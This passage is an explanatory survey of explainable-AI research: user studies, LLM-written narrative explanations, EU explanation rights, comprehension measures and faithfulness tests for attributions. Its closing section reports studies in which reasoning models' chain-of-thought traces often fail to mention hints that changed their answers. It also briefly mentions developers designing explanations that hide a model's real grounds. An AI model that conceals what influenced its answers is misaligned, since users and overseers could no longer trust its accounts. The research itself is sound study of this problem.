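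The first experiment, with 1,250 people, varied the number of features in the model and whether participants could see how much each feature counted. Some participants had a model with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others had a model with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw these amounts, and half saw only the model's prediction. Everyone saw the same flats with all eight features listed, and both models gave the same rounded prediction for the flats that the researchers compared across all groups, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

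After practising on ten flats, participants worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual one, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see how the two-feature model worked guessed its predictions best. People who could see how the eight-feature model worked did worst, even compared with those who saw no workings. The researchers had predicted the first result but found the second in a later analysis.

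People also did not make better use of a model they could predict. On ordinary flats, those who could see how the two-feature model worked followed it no more closely than those given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. On average, both groups would have done better if they had copied the model's figure instead of adjusting it.

The last flat was chosen because the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without considering the number of bedrooms. Participants with a model overestimated the price compared with those who had none, and people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated figure than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result with 750 new participants after cutting prices to a tenth, so New York's unusual prices do not explain it.

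One possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind. Participants who could do the model's sum reached its high figure before giving their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the sum seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure and stayed near that. The other possible cause was information overload. People busy with the model's numbers might not have noticed the bathrooms.

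In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the open model disappeared. That result fits either anchoring or overload. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, gave more support to overload. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could not anchor them, yet people with the open model still did worse. A red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved everyone's estimates and essentially removed the gap.

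The participants were lay people who used one simple model and saw very few unusual flats. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms at once. The value of seeing the model's coefficients also depends on the task. The researchers themselves designed the test by reading the coefficients, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer looking for faults needs the same display that distracted people pricing flats. A bank might do better to show its loan officers a warning about an unusual application first and keep the model's workings behind a button, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest for decision aids in general.

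### Turning scores into stories

Another way to spare people the numbers is to turn them into prose. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a dataset, a model's prediction and the SHAP values for that prediction. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that used only the most important features and ended with a summary. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes these narratives, which connect features to the decision by cause and effect, from the output of older software, which only restated the scores in sentences.

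To find out whether stories help, Martens and colleagues asked 68 lay people to play a bank employee reviewing a model's credit decisions. Each person answered four questions with a story and the same four with a SHAP plot, always about different applicants. The percentages show how many answered correctly or, in the last row, agreed with the model:

| Task | With a story | With a plot |
|---|---|---|
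| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide whether to lend | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first row is the most striking but probably the least informative, because GPT-4 was told to end every story with a summary and participants were asked for one. The second row is better evidence of understanding, since participants had to work out how the model would behave in a new situation. The gain was 16 percentage points, but about a third of people still got it wrong. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Some of the differences may also come from the applicants' files, since some can be harder to interpret than others.

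The stories suited lay people much better than data scientists. In separate surveys, 79.7% of lay people agreed that the stories made them more confident in their understanding, compared with 38.9% of 36 data scientists. Yet 91.7% of the same data scientists expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience. Several of them preferred the plot for their own work because the story mostly repeated it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* credits the method with improving comprehension among domain experts as well, but Martens and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically target such experts, so a loan officer might react like either group.

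People can also find a story convincing when it has little to do with the model. In another survey, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why an image classifier had mislabelled a photograph, then read one by GPT-4. In one version, GPT-4 was told which part of the picture changed the label when blurred, and 75.4% of respondents found its story at least as convincing as their own. In the other version, it was given only a description of the picture and the wrong label, and 66.8% found its story at least as convincing as their own.

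A sample loan story that Martens and colleagues print wrongly describes the applicant as living in "their own house", though the data table lists the housing as rented. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes an automatic check in which a second LLM extracts the claims from a story so that software can compare them with the SHAP table. This could catch some contradictions, but it cannot verify the causes that GPT-4 adds, such as poor health making it hard for a pupil to concentrate on mathematics, because the table contains no causes. For these additions, the paper explores measures such as perplexity, which reflects how predictable a text is to a language model, but a false explanation can also be very predictable. Miller found that people want causes, and an LLM readily supplies them, so a bank that sends out such stories should mark which parts come from the model that made the decision.

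### What EU law requires

NIST lets developers choose the audience for an explanation, but under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the audience is the person affected by the decision. When an organisation makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment in the case of the €10 phone contract, defines this phrase.

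Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that had assessed the customer's credit, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. The explanation was short and simple, but she could not have worked out from it why she was refused. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

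The Court of Justice began by comparing translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must satisfy all of them.

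The court also reasoned from the purpose of the information. The GDPR entitles people to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The law also requires the organisation to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula does not meet this requirement because most people cannot understand it. Nor does a detailed description of every step, even in ordinary words, because it is not concise and leaves the reader to find the important parts. The judges relied on the text and purpose of the law, but their conclusion is consistent with the experiments with flats, in which people who saw all eight of the model's amounts understood it worst.

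The organisation must explain the procedure it actually followed, and the explanation must be clear enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot refuse on the ground that the system is too complicated to explain. The national court must decide whether a counterfactual is enough. If the Vienna court confirms that the score sent to the customer differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference as well. The loan applicant's bank would probably have to state plainly, in addition to giving its counterfactual, which of her data the model used, including her postcode if it used that.

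A company cannot avoid the duty to explain just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it and decides how much that person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

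Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. It applies when an organisation bases its decision on the system's output, so the bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then.

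## How comprehension is measured

Most lay people felt Martens and colleagues' stories made them more confident in their understanding, but in a separate experiment many readers still mispredicted what the model would do. Researchers treat both confidence and prediction accuracy as evidence about comprehension, so it matters which one a study reports.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the more rigorous options into three levels:

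- *Application-grounded evaluation* uses real people and real tasks. A bank could give its own loan officers real applications and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch with the explanations and without them.
- *Human-grounded evaluation* uses real people and simplified tasks. The bank could recruit lay people online and ask them to predict the model's decisions on invented applicants.
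- *Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no people. A program computes a score that stands in for clarity, such as the number of rules in a model.

Tests on real tasks are slow and expensive, but they directly measure whether an explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the machine's explanations with ones that humans write, a harder standard to beat than no explanation. Simplified tasks allow more participants at lower cost, though they may leave out whatever makes the real task difficult. Computed scores are the cheapest, but they are useful only after studies with people have shown that better scores go with better understanding. For example, three rules are presumably easier to follow than thirty, but counting rules can't show whether three rules are easier to follow than three past cases.

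Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

The true figure is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users, which is still low for a field that claims to make AI understandable to humans.

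Some of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### What researchers ask people to do

Researchers who do test people have several instruments. Here is how each might look if the bank wanted to know whether someone understood its lending model:

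| Instrument | Example |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new applicant earns £30,000 and owes £9,000. Will the model pass or refuse him? |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model refused a woman who earns £38,000 and owes £14,000. What would it have done if she had owed £10,000? |
| Question of fact | Which of these four items does the model use? |
| Free description | Explain in your own words how the model reaches a decision. |
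| Rating scale | How strongly do you agree that you understand how the model works? |

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. Their score is how often they match the model, whether or not the model is right. But people can match a model they don't understand. If a loan model refuses four applicants in five, someone who always answers "refuse" will score 80%. If the model is usually right, an experienced lender can score well by judging the applicants herself. Careful experimenters therefore balance the test cases so that neither strategy does better than guessing.

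For counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later researchers have tended to show people the change and ask for the new output, because this is easier to run at scale. This test can miss misunderstandings if the answers are too coarse. For example, someone might mistake the Shapley value of the refused applicant's debt for the points she would gain by cutting that debt to the average. They would still correctly predict that she would pass after the cut.

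Factual questions are quick to mark, but they mostly test whether people remember what they read. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may guess an answer or recognise one they could not have produced.

A questionnaire can also miss what people wrongly add to an explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about both what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. They found explanations easiest to understand when they did well on the questions about stated information and badly on the others. The bank could check for this by showing the applicant the counterfactual about her debt and asking whether her postcode affected the decision. The correct answer is that she can't tell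 from the explanation.

A free description can reveal beliefs that the tester didn't think to ask about, but it takes much longer to mark and measures people's writing and confidence as well as their understanding. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, two participants who gave otherwise insightful answers lost points because they hesitated.

Rating scales are the easiest method to use. The best known is from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which defines explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system or process. In preparing the scale, they identified qualities such as sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness and accuracy. Users may not be able to tell these qualities apart. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 scenarios and finds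 that the ratings for most qualities, including completeness, trust and overall satisfaction, rose and fell together. A long questionnaire may therefore measure little more than a user's general impression.

How comprehension is measured can change which explanation ranks highest. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people perceived a transparent explanation of the algorithm as more understandable than Shapley values, but those shown Shapley values scored higher on the test of understanding. Shapley values also gave people the false impression that they knew enough to change the outcome.

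### Simulatability gain and leaked answers

Researchers measure what an explanation contributes by calculating the simulatability gain, which is people's accuracy in predicting the model's output with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

Suppose a group of loan officers study some past decisions by their bank's model, then make 300 predictions of what it will decide and get 240 (80%) right. A second group study the same decisions with explanations attached and get 258 of 300 (86%) right, a gain of 6 percentage points. Some researchers instead report the ratio of the two accuracies, here 1.075. Others normalise the gain by dividing it by the largest gain possible, 20 points, which gives 30%. If the predictions are independent of one another, a six-point gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 300 predictions per group, and far short with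 50.

An explanation can also greatly improve people's predictions without teaching them anything about the model. Suppose the officers see the explanation of each decision while they are predicting it. If the explanation reads "debts too high for income", they will all predict a refusal. Their accuracy may approach 100% because the explanations reveal the answers, but they may have no idea what the model will do with the next file. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, an attribution that encodes only the model's prediction and would therefore earn a perfect score without explaining anything.

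Experimenters can keep explanations from giving away the test answers by letting people study explanations of some cases and then testing them on new cases without explanations. In a counterfactual test, experimenters can explain the original decision and ask about an altered version of the case.

### Which explanations help people predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both precautions to compare five kinds of explanation. Thirty-two trained undergraduates gave more than 2,100 responses about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 of a model's decisions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again.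 The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so giving the true answer would match its output only half the time.

Only two explanation methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (±9), from an average of about 71%. Prototypes, which show a similar case the model has learned, raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±9), from about 63%. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Combining four kinds of explanation produced no clear gain, although students rated the combination among the best.

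One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One explanation, an anchor, identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that rating. The altered review began "A teary film", and the model rated it negative. The anchor could not help anyone predict the negative rating, because it described only what the model does when "bittersweet" is present.

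The students' ratings did not predict which explanations would help them. For film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal note that this does not rule out a relationship.

Even the two gains are uncertain. They come from twenty comparisons on overlapping data, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one apparent success in that many. Colin and colleagues also object that everyone saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the examples a second time.

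Colin and colleagues therefore gave each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the decisions of image classifiers and compared six attribution methods, which produce maps highlighting parts of a picture. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new pictures without explanations. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any map at all made people pay more attention. These maps did not help, and on two of the three tasks people who saw them did slightly worse than those who saw none.

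The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output with 84% accuracy, compared with 63% for those without explanations. The second classifier identified leaves from details such as veins that lay people would not know to look for. People who studied saliency maps were 13 points more accurate than those without explanations after five pictures, but only 4 points more accurate after fifteen, perhaps because the group without explanations was learning from the examples alone. The third task was to predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and no explanation method helped.

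Colin and colleagues suggest that the methods failed on the foxes because a highlighted region shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A bright patch over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the shape, the width or something else mattered. In their data, attributions helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. There were few fox pictures, but this explanation fits Rudin's example of near-identical maps for a husky and a flute.

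The study also tested whether a computed score could replace human participants. The standard score for how well a map matches the classifier's behaviour did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful.

Predicting a model's output is still a simplified task. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier work arguing that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models reliably predict how well a person and an AI will perform together. A bank that wants its officers to catch the model's mistakes will eventually have to test whether they can.

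### Language models as explainers and as test subjects

In these experiments, researchers applied separate methods to a model to produce the explanations, but an LLM can also explain its own answers. In January 2026, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's behavior, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the first answer and then with it. Some explanations were reasoning traces, and others were rationales that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

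Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but the accuracy gain is only about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. The effect also depended on how they had altered the question. Accuracy rose 6 percentage points when the follow-up added relevant facts, but fell 2 points on one set of follow-ups written by an LLM.

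Participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils helped one participant predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. One participant took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

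Hong and Roth gave a similar test to two other LLMs, which they call judges. The weaker judge gained about 31 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. These gains are not directly comparable with the human figure, because the judges first had to decide whether the information allowed them to infer an answer, while people had to guess every time. Part of the judges' gain may therefore come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the LLM judge and the humans made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

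LLM judges are attractive because they can take thousands of tests at little cost. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined what they do with the explanations. LLMs tried to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that identified people's professions from short biographies. Half of the test cases were classifier errors.

Some LLMs scored above 70% at predicting the classifier's decisions on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of those decisions. An LLM that solved the task perfectly would score 50%, because the classifier was wrong half the time. To reach 70%, it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The LLMs were probably solving the task themselves and making some of the same errors.

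Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one test on dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another showed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the dentist class. The LLM's average score was 71.2% with either method.

Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents the LLM from answering from its knowledge of professions alone, but an explanation can then leak which class is which. Poché and colleagues created a fake explanation that consisted only of the real class name, so that "Class_0" came with the word "surgeon". It revealed nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every genuine method they tested.

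They recommend including a fake explanation of this kind in every such test, along with more of the classifier's mistakes and tasks that LLMs cannot easily solve unaided. Explanations made a clearer difference on one hard task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance. The LLMs in the study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out reasoning before answering, so larger models might use explanations better. For now, a gain measured on an LLM is weak evidence that people would benefit.

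### Felt and demonstrated understanding

GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Psychologists had found a similar gap with everyday objects long before. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which is people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

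1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of how each one works.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

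People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or of procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A counterfactual explanation could encourage this mistake. The refused applicant knows that owing £10,000 would have got her the loan, and may think this means she knows how the model scores people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another reason, that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

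Michael Chromik and colleagues found the illusion with explainable AI in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people in their study who had seen supposedly understandable explanations felt that they understood a model, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. This suggests having people make some predictions before they rate their understanding on a scale.

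A more precise scale helps only in part. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six statements about how predictable a system seems, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a classifier that judged whether texts were positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable people found the classifier but not how well they predicted it. Making its outputs more random made people's predictions less accurate, but people did not find the classifier less predictable. Answers on the scale were somewhat related to people's accuracy, so feelings of understanding are some evidence of comprehension, but they can miss changes that an experimenter wants to detect.

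A September 2026 study by Verheyden and colleagues compared felt and demonstrated understanding among users of FairAware, a tool for checking fairness. FairAware shows how a system that suggests job vacancies treats different groups, such as women or people aged 18 to 33, and combines four measures of fairness into an overall score. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers used it online for about 17 minutes. Before and after, they took a test that asked them to answer factual questions, make predictions and give descriptions in their own words. The descriptions were worth almost half of the marks.

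The median score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Participants then rated how well they understood the tool, using questions adapted from the scale by Hoffman and colleagues. These ratings correlated only weakly with the test scores (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). They correlated more strongly (0.51) with how familiar people already were with fairness measures, but this familiarity had no clear relation to test scores. People who found the tool mentally demanding rated their understanding lower, though they did not score significantly worse.

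Some participants rated their understanding highly but gave empty answers, such as "because it is very clear", while others gave good answers but rated themselves modestly. Seven people named a diagram of how the attributes were related as the most helpful part of the tool, but only two of them used it for its intended task, and two others could not read it correctly. Part of the gap between ratings and performance may come from the measures, because the ratings also covered how useful the tool was, and there is no validated test of how well people understand fairness measures.

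Participants also had to name the group that the system disadvantaged most on an attribute of their choice, and 42 of the 70 did so correctly. Neither their test scores nor their ratings predicted who would succeed. The only significant predictor Verheyden and colleagues report was time spent on the task. They point out that the tool shows at a glance which groups score worst, so people can find the answer without understanding the measures behind it. That may be enough to flag a possible bias, but it may not be enough to decide which measure of fairness an employer should use, since some participants who rated their understanding highly had misunderstood specific measures.

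## Whether an explanation is true to the system

People can understand an explanation perfectly and still learn something false from it. The Explanation Accuracy principle addresses this risk. Researchers also call explanation accuracy faithfulness, fidelity or correctness, and it is independent of decision accuracy. A bank's letter can be true or false whether or not the refusal was sensible:

| | The letter is true | The letter is false |
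|---|---|---|
| The refusal is right | A man would have defaulted. The model marked him down for his debts, and the letter says so. | A man would have defaulted. The model marked him down for his postcode, but the letter blames his debts. |
| The refusal is wrong | A woman would have repaid. The model marked her down for her debts, and the letter says so. | A woman would have repaid. The model marked her down for her postcode, but the letter blames her debts. |

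If the letter is true, the woman can reply that she has savings to cover her debts, but if it is false, she may spend two years paying them off and then get a second refusal. A false letter to the man does less immediate harm but is harder to discover, because his refusal was sound and so nobody has much reason to query it.

A bank can measure the accuracy of its lending decisions by waiting to see who repays, but it has no similar record for checking explanations of those decisions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what was important to a model would not need to estimate it. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests.

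### Deleting, retraining and randomising

The simplest test is to remove the inputs identified as important in the explanation and see how much the output changes. If the explanation for a rejected loan is the applicant's debt, the bank can replace that debt with an average figure and run the model again. With a photograph, researchers blank out pixels in order of their claimed importance, starting with the most important. The faster the classifier's performance falls, the better the explanation scores.

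Hooker and colleagues demonstrated a serious flaw in this test with a network that classified 76.7% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

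Hooker and colleagues used this result to build a second test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every picture, train new networks on what is left, and measure how far accuracy drops. To check the idea, they made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

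They then applied ROAR to 18 methods on three large collections of photographs. The basic methods did no better than picking pixels at random. These included plain gradient maps, which are the saliency maps described earlier, and integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The original SmoothGrad, which also combines noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate despite needing more computation.

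Retraining has its own drawback, because the new network is not the one the explanation was about. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the images the same and replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned ought to change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps did change. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back through the network and keeps only the positive signals, produced almost the same map throughout. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original, but the outline of a bird in the image remained visible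 after many layers had become random.

In a second check, they shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new pictures. Even so, an analyst could have mistaken some of these networks' maps for genuine explanations.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model or training data. Outlines usually follow the object in the photograph, so such a map looks convincing. A radiologist might see a neat tracing of a lung whether or not the network had learned anything about lungs. Adebayo and colleagues' checks can rule out a method like this, but passing them shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and the map may still highlight the wrong things.

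Researchers can also create a case where they know the right answer, which they rarely do with real data. For example, they can train a classifier on pictures in which only a watermark distinguishes the two classes, then check whether the explanation highlights the watermark. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a model can classify such pictures accurately without relying on the intended feature. A true explanation of such a model will fail the test.

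### Why the tests disagree

Gradient maps pass Adebayo and colleagues' checks but did no better than chance in ROAR. Both results can be right. The maps depend on the model, but the pixels they rank highest are not the ones whose removal would most reduce a new network's accuracy.

For example, suppose a loan model uses an applicant's debt but ignores her number of credit cards, and that people with more cards nearly always owe more. An explanation that names debt is true. It does well in the deletion test because the score changes when the bank replaces the debt figure. It does badly in the retraining test because a new model trained without debt figures learns to use the number of cards and is almost as accurate. The retraining test measures whether the data contains a substitute for debt, not whether this model uses debt.

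Results also vary within a single type of test. Baer and colleagues note that deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted feature and can differ between predicted classes. Many of these scores also partly measure how compact or complete an explanation is. A developer who advertises an explanation as "90% faithful" should therefore say which test produced the figure and what replaced the deleted features.

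### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

Some problems lie in the explanations themselves, and better tests would not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. In a *complete* method, the features' numbers sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output, just as the refused applicant's Shapley values summed to −30. In a *linear* method, if the model only adds up separate effects, each feature's number must depend on that feature's effect alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

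Two invented models that score people on debt alone show the problem. Both give 600 to a typical borrower who owes £4,000, and both give 570 to a woman who owes £14,000. If the typical borrower is the point of comparison, any complete method gives her debt a value of −30 in both models. But the models treat her quite differently:

- In the first, every extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 3 points. If she pays off £1,000, she gains 3 points.
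- In the second, the score falls to 560 at £12,000 and then climbs by 5 points per £1,000. If she pays off £1,000, she loses 5 points.

She cannot tell from the −30 which way her score would move. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity exists at every input, provided the type of model is flexible enough to include bends like the one in the second example. Neural networks of reasonable size are. For any rule a person might use to infer the model's behaviour from the attribution alone,

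$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behaviour that is present, such as a score that rises when debt falls. Specificity is how often it correctly indicates that the behaviour is absent. Both are measured on the model where the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 50% on each, which already reaches the limit.

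The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the models people actually build. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which way to change that feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

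Shapley values are a poor guide to what someone should change, though that doesn't make them false. For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten pixels for a watermark's influence, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The loan applicant's question takes much less computation to answer, because the bank can enter a debt of £13,000 and read off the new score.

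Inaccurate explanations can also be deliberate, and Phillips and colleagues describe ways in which developers can make explanations hide a model's real grounds.

### Hints that language models leave out

An LLM's explanation is prose, so it has no importance scores to test by deletion. Researchers can instead add a cue meant to sway the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

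Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

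Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint, from 79.4% for hints supposedly taken from a stolen answer key to 35.5% for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

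These percentages are uncertain because they vary widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), it scored 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably made them easier to mention, and the model may have changed between tests. The results also depend on how the traces are judged, and a second method of scoring Young's 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. The studies all found that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but how often is still unclear.

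Users may see even less than these figures imply, because many read only the final answer. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large suggests that users can miss the most accurate part of a chatbot's explanation when they aren't shown its trace.

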